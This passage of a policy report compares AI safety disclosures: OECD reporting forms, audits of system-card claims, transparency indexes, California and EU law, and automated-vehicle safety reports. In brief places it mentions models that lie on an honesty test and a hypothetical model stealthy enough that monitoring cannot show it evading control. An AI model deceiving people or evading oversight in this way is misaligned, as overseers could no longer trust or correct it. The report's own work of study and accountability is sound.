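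The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), avoids the problem by describing practices across 20 reports, theme by theme, rather than judging companies. In its summary of the findings, the OECD says that approaches to risk are as diverse as the areas of concern. It also sees a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency, though 20 volunteers are limited evidence for one. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), Frank Hersey of the news service MLex attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form.

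An analysis of this kind can show which practices companies like to mention, but it is much less useful for telling the companies apart. For example, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, found that all participants reported using several layers of measures to manage risk, but no company would report using only one.

### Version 2.0, question by question

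The first participants asked for ready-made answer options, drop-down menus and clearer guidance, and the OECD largely met these requests. It launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) describes the new version as simpler, more structured and designed particularly with small and medium-sized firms in mind.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has some fields for evidence and a great many boxes to tick, either of which could make a questionnaire "more structured". Of its 31 numbered questions, 30 include boxes. Twelve begin with a choice of yes, no or not applicable, compared with one yes/no field in the first version. Most questions also have room for a description or a link, but five, including those on monitoring models after release and on controlling AI agents, have little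 beyond boxes and lines for "other" answers or the names of tools.

| Subject | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Open question | 18 boxes, then an open question on who approves a release and on what evidence |
| Outside experts | Open question on whether and how the company uses them | A box for independent red-teaming, with a follow-up on government AI safety institutes |
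| Incident reports | Yes or no | A box, then an open question on how the company uses them |
| Limits on severe risk | Part of an open question | Separate open question on thresholds |
| Frequency of security reviews | Open question | A box for reviewing security "regularly" |
| Model weights | Part of an open question | A box for secure storage, then an open question on security in general |
| Public documentation | Open question | Yes or no, boxes for the contents, and links |
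| AI agents | None | Yes or no, then boxes for types of control |

Some of these changes are clear improvements. The empty yes/no question about incident reports is now an open one that requires companies to explain how such reports lead them to update their risk assessments and correct problems. The question about release decisions covers who has the authority, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. A full answer would supply much of the standard missing from OpenAI's answer about o1. The OECD also now asks for links in six places, for instance to published test results, and a reader can check a link in seconds.

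The questionnaire covers testing itself less well. A company that ticks "independent third-party red teaming" doesn't have to name the tester, the model or the date, and there is no field for what the tester found. OpenAI described who had tested GPT-4o and o1 in response to a question that has since been removed. OpenAI could still put those details under "other", in the optional comments or in its answer about release decisions, but nothing on the form prompts it to.

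The boxes also become easier to tick as a company grows. In the question on public documentation, companies select what they publish "for any of your AI products", so a company with 50 products can truthfully tick the box for red-teaming results if it has published them for just one. The question on security measures used in testing works the same way, covering any of a company's AI technologies. Version 2.0 lets organisations state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI, which clears up one confusion that the Tokyo researchers reported, but the other, between a model and a whole company, largely remains.

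Nearly every question has a field for "Tools used / Metrics used", where companies enter the name of a metric but not its value. The only quantities the OECD directly requests are the size of the organisation, how often it updates its documents, and an optional estimate of the time and money spent on compliance. Some of the boxes hardly describe safeguards. Under copyright, for example, a company can tick that it consults or employs an intellectual property lawyer.

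Companies that fill in the form have helped to design it. Ema and colleagues list Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the contributors to the first version, along with research institutes and the non-profit SaferAI. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft worked on version 2.0 through an informal task force led by the OECD. This involvement makes it more likely that companies can answer the questions, but the form may be less likely to include questions they would find uncomfortable.

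Guidance can also make companies' answers more alike. For each question in the first version, the Japanese ministry's guide lists typical elements of an answer, drawn from reports already filed. For the question on testing, it suggests red-teaming, stress tests, bias checks and several other methods, and notes that some organisations do the work themselves while others hire outsiders. It doesn't suggest naming the model, the date or the result. A company filing for the first time that followed this advice would write a respectable answer that could describe any company, and the next guide could then use that answer as a typical example.

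### Who has filed

The first version drew 25 reports. For version 2.0, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file. Fewer than half had done so by the end of November 2026. Those yet to file include Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando.

The OECD's list of filings grew by 35 reports during 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had filed before, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The other 19 came from first-time filers, including the model developer Cohere, the advertising company Criteo and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Nine of the original 25 organisations hadn't filed again, though the OECD expects a new report every year, and their old reports were still on the list. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had never filed, even though Meta and Mistral AI had helped to shape the first version of the questionnaire.

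Reports received by 1 September 2026 are due to feed into the OECD's next analytical review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. That review does not seem to have appeared yet. Tick boxes will make the review easier to write, because the OECD can count how many organisations ticked each one. They will also make it easy for others to rank companies by number of ticks, a cruder version of what participants objected to in Tokyo. A tick shows only that the company chose to tick the box, because the OECD now states that it doesn't review, screen or verify reports before publication.

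### Wide participation against detail

The OECD has a reasonable case for a lighter form. A small firm that uses another company's model has no red team and no weights to guard, and 38 text boxes might well put it off. The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told IT-Online that the streamlined process would particularly help small and medium-sized firms. Filling in a form can also improve a company's own practices. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed valued how it had made different departments talk to each other, which happens even if no outsider reads the answers.

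The number of newcomers suggests that the simpler form is working, although the OECD and several governments also promoted version 2.0, which may have drawn some of them. Most of the newcomers, however, aren't the companies whose safety promises worry people. The list now includes a Korean preparatory school as well as the developers of some of the world's most capable models. The school's report on how it handles AI is useful, but readers gain little from comparing its answers with OpenAI's.

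It is more useful to compare the few companies that develop the most capable models, and the loss of detail matters for that comparison. Under Version 2.0, a company can still write 60 pages if it wants to, and the prompts on incidents, thresholds and release decisions are better than before. But a company that prefers to say little about its testing can now tick boxes instead, which makes the missing detail harder to notice than it was in a 20-word answer.

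The OECD could have asked for more detail without burdening small firms. Version 2.0 already sorts organisations by role and marks which questions suit each one, but only one question, on the sources of training data, is marked for model developers alone. The OECD could also ask developers to complete the outside-testing fields described earlier for their most capable released model. Small firms would skip these fields, and a company that has already spent months testing its model could complete them in a few minutes.

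## How much of a system card or safety framework can a reader check?

AI companies disclose the most about safety in documents whose format they choose. These include their safety frameworks and the system cards they publish with most major models, which describe each model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be very long. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 of them. In 2026, two researchers separately tried to measure how much of this material a reader can check.

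### Two audits with different yardsticks

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers to see whether someone could validate each claim using only the information the developer released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric and found 21% of them, or about 13, directly verifiable.

Most of the failures came from ambiguous wording, incomplete accounts of the test procedure, or missing access to what the evaluation required. For example, a company's claim that its model "rarely" helps with cyberattacks is ambiguous. If the company writes that the model refused 98% of harmful requests, but not how it chose the requests or graded the replies, its account of the procedure is incomplete. If it explains all of that and keeps the requests private, a reader can understand the test but can't run it.

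Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined a broader set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many companies' models. On an "OECD-aligned" three-point scale, Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well-supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the remaining 42% or so in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% rated well-supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

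The 21% and 38% figures measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether a reader could reproduce a claim, while Mahule asked how well the documents supported it. A company could support a claim with a detailed account of a private test that no reader could repeat. The documents also differ. Many models on Hugging Face are free to download, so a reader can rerun a test on them, and the HELM reports come from outside testers who aim to publish comparable results.

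Chaudhury's sample of 61 claims is also small. If it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Mahule gives a narrower range, 33.5% to 42.8%, for the share of well-supported claims. Neither range accounts for disagreement about how to score a claim, and two people scoring the White House promises disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. Mahule's finding about safety claims is more informative than either headline figure because it compares different kinds of claim on the same scale.

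Readers can check some claims without evidence from the company. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a claim "prompt-testable" if someone can write prompts whose answers provide evidence about it. Anyone with access to a model can test the claim that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Claims about accuracy or supportiveness take more judgement because the tester has to assess the answer's content, not just look for a refusal. Prompt testing helps least with claims about what a model can't do. If the model fails, the tester may have asked badly, or the safeguards may have blocked an answer the model could have given.

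### Following one claim below a threshold

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the term "threshold-absence claims" for statements that a model hasn't reached a dangerous level of capability. These claims matter because companies often promise stronger safeguards only for models that cross a threshold.

OpenAI made such a claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first it had classified as "High" for cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the monitoring group that had earlier criticised the Seoul signatories. She argues that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed, saying the extra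 safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

To check that claim, a reader would have to follow six links, from the model that OpenAI tested to the conclusion it drew.

| Link | In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex | Can a reader check it? |
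|---|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI names the product | Partly. Anyone can try the released product, but only OpenAI and its testers know which version they tested |
| Test | OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy | No. Any test is a substitute for the real question |
| Score | A result on a substitute test | Not as proof. It can't show how the model would do on the real question |
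| Threshold | Independent operation over "extended periods" | No. The phrase could mean three hours or three weeks |
| Human baseline | The natural choice is the time a skilled person needs for the same work | No. It needs a suitable test and a defined length of time |
| Judgement | OpenAI concluded that the model lacks the ability | Only the rule it applied, which is public |

The public argument was therefore mostly about the rule OpenAI had applied. OpenAI called the wording of its voluntary safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, "ambiguous". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler examined the wording and concluded that it wasn't. Gallagher also found that OpenAI wrote in the safety report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.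 Anyone can compare those two passages in a few minutes, but outsiders had little evidence on the more important question of whether the model could work alone for a week.

METR's estimates for the later GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely, which partly excuses OpenAI for lacking a robust test. But such uncertainty is also a reason not to assume that a model falls below the threshold. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it seems instead to have treated the model as below the threshold despite the uncertainty.

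Even the model version, the simplest of the six links, can be hard to establish. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, which then scored 84.6% on a test of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further ones. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which may be true, but only Google can confirm it.

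A numerical threshold is much easier to check. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That is debatable, but readers could see that the score exceeded the limit. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. A company can aim just below a precise limit, so readers also need to know how it ran the test.

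### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has fields for most of these links. McCaslin and colleagues developed its 28 criteria, in six groups, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The first group covers relevance: the danger the test relates to, the result that would rule that danger in or out, and an example question with an answer. The second covers the number and type of questions and how the testers graded the answers. For the third, the company reports the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods it used to draw out the model's best performance. For the fourth, it reports scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and for the fifth, a human baseline or a reason for not having one. The last group covers judgement: the company's overall conclusion,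 what evidence would have falsified it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. The company can leave those out, show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, eight were fully met in at least one report, eight were only partly met, and seven were not met in any. Results for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the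 Gemini report.

All three companies released these reports before the STREAM standard existed, so the scores are a baseline and don't measure how companies responded to it. The scores are probably higher than the industry norm, because the researchers chose unusually detailed reports. The three graders had also helped write the standard. Two of them scored most tests independently, all three discussed the differences, and they invited the companies' safety teams to object.

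Reed and colleagues also show how a score can mislead a reader who lacks one detail about the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. A reader who knew only the scores and the name of the test would wrongly conclude that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this area. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, which may have been too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI disclosed which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so OpenAI was hardly concealing the difference.

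The human baseline made a similar difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, and this comparison showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. It is accurate to describe the model as slightly better than the last one or as about as good as an expert, but only the second description suggests a possible danger. The comparison with experts is imperfect, because they had taken the harder version of the virology test.

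None of the three reports gave specific conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's capabilities. Companies could state them without revealing anything sensitive, since a sentence such as "we would have classified the model as dangerous if it had scored above 60%" doesn't help anyone make a weapon. But such a sentence would commit the company to a conclusion before it had seen the result.

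### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is broader than STREAM, which covers one kind of test in depth. The index covers a company's flagship model, from its training data to its effects on the economy. It has 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a satisfactory answer. One indicator, for instance, is whether the company discloses the five largest sources of a particular type of training data.

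*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. A middle group of seven (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 36. OpenAI, which had come first in the study of the White House promises, lost 14 points in a year, and Meta lost 29.

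The fall in the average exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years, and some companies withdrew facts they had published, which is easy to spot with a fixed list of indicators. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

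Wan and colleagues found a pattern similar to Chaudhury's in how companies report testing. Companies tend to publish many evaluation results, but often with too little detail about the method for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the skill being tested. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

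The Index also depends on companies' willingness to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to compile the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own reports the year before.

### What California and the EU require

Companies could ignore both STREAM and the Index, but California and the EU have since made some disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. In the law's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature concluded that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

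The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework on set subjects, but the company decides what to write about each one. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, lists the subjects as thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, reviews before deployment, internal governance, outside evaluations, cybersecurity and the handling of incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. The 30-day rule applies to the unannounced revisions that Zhu found.

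Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, the report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include the results of risk assessments done under their own frameworks and describe the role of any outside evaluators. A company that already includes all this in a system card doesn't have to write anything new.

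Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) matches the code's first three measures to the Act's rules on technical documentation, information for businesses that build on a model, and training data. The code's Model Documentation Form has set fields for facts such as the model's size, training process and energy use. The form marks each field for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or businesses that build on the model, but marks none for the public. The code does encourage companies to consider publishing what they can.

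| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Full version for the AI Office, summary for the public |
| Facts about the model | A short public list | A long form for authorities and business customers |
| Results of risk assessments | In a public report | In a report to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Training data | Not covered | Public summary on an official template |

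In California, companies choose most of the facts that readers see. The EU collects more precise facts but shows most of them only to regulators. Regulators can act on what they read, and companies may tell them things they would never publish. But information that only regulators see does little to help an outsider check whether a company kept a promise.

The main exception is the summary of training data, which the AI Act requires companies to publish. The AI Office issued a template for it in July 2025. More than six months later, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found that no major provider had published a summary, although many had released updated models. The paper's framework for judging the quality of summaries therefore could not be applied to these providers.

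Other documentation under the Act is better. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of AI models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions based on the Act. The average was 26.9 points out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model developed with the Act in mind from the start, came first with 38. The smaller Apertus 8B came second with 32, so designing a model for compliance still left gaps.

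### The missing risk tiers

The clearest dispute over compliance so far is about a set of labels. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses as both its safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For three of the four, it describes capability tiers from 1 to 3.

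Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned a tier to any major model since then. They checked the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and found no mention of the tiers. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It also said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under that framework, it had classified Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

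This defence has some merit for cyberattacks. Tier 3 in the new document describes a model that can attack well-defended systems without human help, and "Critical" in the old one means much the same, so a reader can make a good guess at the missing tier. The missing tier for loss of control is harder to excuse because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of it that a reader could translate into a tier.

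Under its new framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, stating only that the approach "remains exploratory". A missing tier for manipulation may therefore not breach anything. But OpenAI lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability it currently estimates. SB 53 seems to require OpenAI to publish that estimate if it made one for Astra. If it didn't make one, it seems to have departed from its own framework. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

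Outsiders could spot the problem because OpenAI had defined a small set of labels and then left them out. The omission was easy to check, as were the missing safety frameworks after Seoul. The labels themselves would have been less informative. In comments on a draft report for California, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, argued that calling a model's risk "low" or "medium" is of limited value unless experts have enough detail to criticise and repeat the tests. OpenAI decides on a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which no outsider can repeat. The top tier for loss of control, Tier 3, is especially hard to check because it describes a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. A clean test result might therefore mean either that the model is safe or that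 it is in Tier 3.

### New facts or old text under new headings

OpenAI says in its announcement that its new compliance framework "applies relevant parts" of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. That is a fair description of much of the text, and the law did not require more.

The headings did make some difference. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Thirteen months later, manipulation was back as one of the four headings in the compliance document. OpenAI said there that it was still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, and that it thought monitoring after release would work better than testing beforehand. This is a small disclosure, but OpenAI might not have made it without the heading. Microsoft had listed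 three tracked capabilities in its Hiroshima answers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a log of changes and an appendix of thresholds under five headings, including loss of control and manipulation.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the law doesn't cover, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause two months later. Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stricter rules, so she isn't a neutral judge. But a company that must follow whatever it writes in one document and can freely revise another has an obvious incentive, as she describes, to put its boldest promises in the second.

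The strongest evidence that a form can lead companies to disclose new facts comes from the Transparency Index, which has no legal force. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to fill in reports themselves, and 14 did. According to Wan and colleagues, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models. These companies had volunteered and knew that the researchers would publish their scores, so the form alone doesn't explain the new disclosures.

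The indicators also call for more specific information than SB 53's headings do. A paragraph from an old policy can't answer a question about a company's five largest data sources unless it names them, but it can easily fill a section on "mitigation strategies". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this kind of problem a "specification gap", a gap between a disclosure rule's goals and the disclosures it requires. The European training-data template has the opposite problem, because it calls for particular facts but the largest companies had left it blank.

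*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. There is a reasonable argument for not specifying that level. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best safety standards, and sees the law's flexibility as a strength. A rule based on the tests used in 2025 might well have been useless by the end of 2026.

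That argument applies to thresholds and safeguards more than to reporting. California could let companies decide what counts as dangerous and still require them to report the model version they tested, the score, the human baseline and the result that would have changed their conclusion. Those fields would still make sense after the tests changed.

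## What did free-form safety reports for automated vehicles reveal?

A decade ago, companies were testing automated vehicles on American public roads without any federal safety standard for the software that drove them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted these companies to explain voluntarily how they were keeping the public safe. It first proposed a form with boxes to mark and sign. A year later it dropped the form and let companies write reports in any format they liked.

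### The letter that never took effect

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) proposed that companies send the agency a Safety Assessment Letter for each automated driving system. The letter would cover 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, ethics and validation methods (how a company tests whether its vehicle is safe). For each area, the company would mark that it met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area was not applicable. An authorised official would sign and date each answer and give their name and title. NHTSA hoped the signatures would encourage awareness and oversight inside the company.

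The letter was a yes/no attestation and, as is usual with that format, compliance was easy to claim. Under system safety, for example, the guidance called for a "robust design and validation process", and almost any engineering department would have marked "meets". NHTSA wanted the letter to be concise, but companies could add material and the agency might ask for more.

But the letter made clearer which system it covered than many AI disclosures do. It concerned one driving system, and NHTSA expected a new letter after any significant update, such as one that let the car drive faster or in different weather. The agency would therefore have known which version each official had signed for, whereas outsiders had trouble establishing which version of Deep Think Google's disclosures covered.

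At a meeting that November, summarised in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Public Meeting* (2016), commenters asked how specific the letters should be and how the agency would decide whether one was sufficient. They pointed out that a test vehicle's hardware and software might change several times a day, so companies needed to know what counted as an update. Industry representatives worried about confidential information, while others wanted NHTSA to publish the letters in full. Carmakers feared that states would make the voluntary letter a condition of testing.

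NHTSA never settled these questions. The letter was to take effect only after a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires US agencies to get approval before they collect information from the public. In September 2017, under a new transportation secretary, NHTSA replaced the whole policy before the letter came into use. The history of automated vehicles therefore can't show whether signed checkboxes would have worked better or worse than the reports that followed.

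In March 2018, Arizona's governor ordered companies testing vehicles with nobody inside to submit a written statement acknowledging that their vehicles complied with federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe state if the system failed, and met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates crashes, found that the state's transport department had no process for verifying these statements.

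Keolis, which operated a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas, made a statement that was easier to contradict. According to NTSB (2021), Keolis had to file a declaration to import a vehicle without a steering wheel, and it told NHTSA that trained attendants would always be positioned where they could take control if necessary. The shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, and investigators found that the attendant didn't have easy access to the manual controller. The statement was specific enough for them to show it was wrong, but they investigated only because the shuttle had crashed.

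### Twelve topics and no set format

NHTSA's 2017 replacement, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, cut the 15 areas to 12 by removing privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. It encouraged companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment describing how they approached each of the 12. Companies chose the layout, wording and level of detail. NHTSA described the guidance as entirely voluntary, with "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism".

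Under the 2016 policy, a company would have stated whether it met the guidance in each area. After the change, it described its approach instead, which even a company with a poor approach could do. The new format gave companies no obvious place to say that they had not met the guidance.

To help companies, NHTSA published its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, a short example for a fictitious vehicle. It covers only crashworthiness, or how well a vehicle protects people in a crash, and has no example for validating the software that drives the car. Some of its prompts are useful, such as the one for a "summary of benchmarks for testing". But federal standards already cover crashworthiness, so companies probably needed less help with it than with the other topics.

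NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing the scheme, lists the aims of the reports. Companies were to show the public that they were considering safety and working with the transport department, encourage the industry to set its own safety norms, and build public trust. They could also "showcase their approach to safety" without revealing trade secrets. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the expected report as a "high-level summary".

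None of these aims requires a company to give readers enough evidence to judge whether its vehicles are safe, so a promotional report may be what NHTSA asked for. The agency says that some states also review the reports before issuing test permits, and that it uses them to prepare for meetings where companies explain their technology and safety evidence. A company that published a vague report could still give NHTSA details in these meetings, but the public wouldn't hear them.

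### Who published and who updated

In February 2025, NHTSA counted 27 of 59 companies that had published a report or directed readers to a safety webpage. The agency estimated that each report took 600 hours, including 90 on validation, and cost about $70,600 in staff time.

NHTSA also wrote that it knew of no company that had updated its full report, though two had added an appendix. NHTSA had missed several updates. Aurora (2022), a developer of self-driving trucks, called its report that year the third edition. Waymo (2017), the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, published its first report in October 2017 and a new one in September 2020. VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* describes these reports as annual and mentions that some advocates likened their format to marketing. Later reports include a fourth edition from Aurora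 (2025) and a new report from the robotaxi developer Motional (2026).

The publication dates in NHTSA's notice are also hard to reconcile with NTSB's count. NTSB had counted 16 companies by the end of 2019, but NHTSA's table includes at most eight by then, counting every undated entry as an early one. Some of the others had probably shut down. NHTSA may also have dated some companies by the latest edition of their reports, in which case the table reflected updates that the agency didn't know about.

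By August 2026, the index in NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* had working links for 26 companies. NHTSA had removed dead links for nine others, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI. The index points to companies' own websites, so a report can disappear when a company closes or redesigns its site. The OECD has the same problem with the links in Anthropic's Hiroshima answers. NHTSA has approval to continue the scheme until April 2028.

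### What two companies disclosed about validation

Figures would help a reader most on validation, which Waymo's report (2020) and Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2021) both cover at length. The table gives the main figures and release standards from their accounts of testing, along with Motional's headline safety record.

| | Waymo, 2020 | Motional, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on public roads | More than 20 million miles | More than one million miles |
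| Driving in simulation | More than 15 billion miles | No figure |
| Test scenarios | More than 20,000 developed at a test track | No figure |
| Safety result | No failure rate for the software tests | No at-fault incidents |
| Standard for release | Software "working as intended" | At least a better balance of risk than average human driving |

Waymo explains its process clearly. It tests each software change first in simulation, then on a few vehicles, usually on a private track before public roads. The tests cover 28 driving skills recommended by the transport department, plus others Waymo added. To test left turns across traffic, for example, it stages dozens of situations on a track and creates hundreds of variations of each in simulation.

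Waymo describes its software testing but doesn't explain how often the software failed or what score a new version had to reach. It releases software more widely after it has "gained greater confidence" in the software's performance. A reader can't tell how much confidence was enough, or what result would have stopped a release.

Waymo's large numbers are also hard to check and not very informative. On one page, Waymo reports simulating about 20 million miles of driving a day in the main text and up to 8 million in a caption. One figure may be left over from an earlier edition. Even if readers knew which was right, they would learn only how much Waymo had tested its software, not how well the software had performed.

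Motional gives fewer numbers but is more candid about the difficulty of proving safety. Its safety drivers take over well before a situation becomes dangerous, which protects the public but means Motional can't directly observe what the car would have done. The company also cites a RAND study that found a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 400 years to show, through road testing alone, a lower rate of fatal collisions than human drivers.

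Motional therefore supplements road testing with other evidence. It counts near-collisions and moments when the driver had to intervene, then recreates some of these in simulation. It also runs backup systems silently while the main system drives, to see when they would have acted. An engineer could learn a good deal from this account, but Motional doesn't report what any of these methods found. It says its process for allowing cars onto public roads has "clear passing criteria" but doesn't state them. It acknowledges that the industry is still debating what rate of unknown hazards is acceptable.

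The chief executive's letter at the front of the report is much more confident than the validation chapter. It presents Motional's vehicles as at least as safe as human drivers and cites the million miles without an at-fault incident. The validation chapter gives good reasons to doubt that this record is strong evidence of safety. Safety drivers could have prevented incidents that the software would have caused. At 25 miles an hour, the fleet in the RAND example would cover nearly nine billion miles, thousands of times Motional's total. Readers would also need to know who decided which incidents were Motional's fault.

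Neither company said what result would have changed its conclusion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later left out the same information in their reports on biological risk. Motional came closest by comparing its vehicle to human drivers, but a reader would also need the human crash rate it used, the vehicle's own crash rate and the margin of error.

### After the death in Tempe

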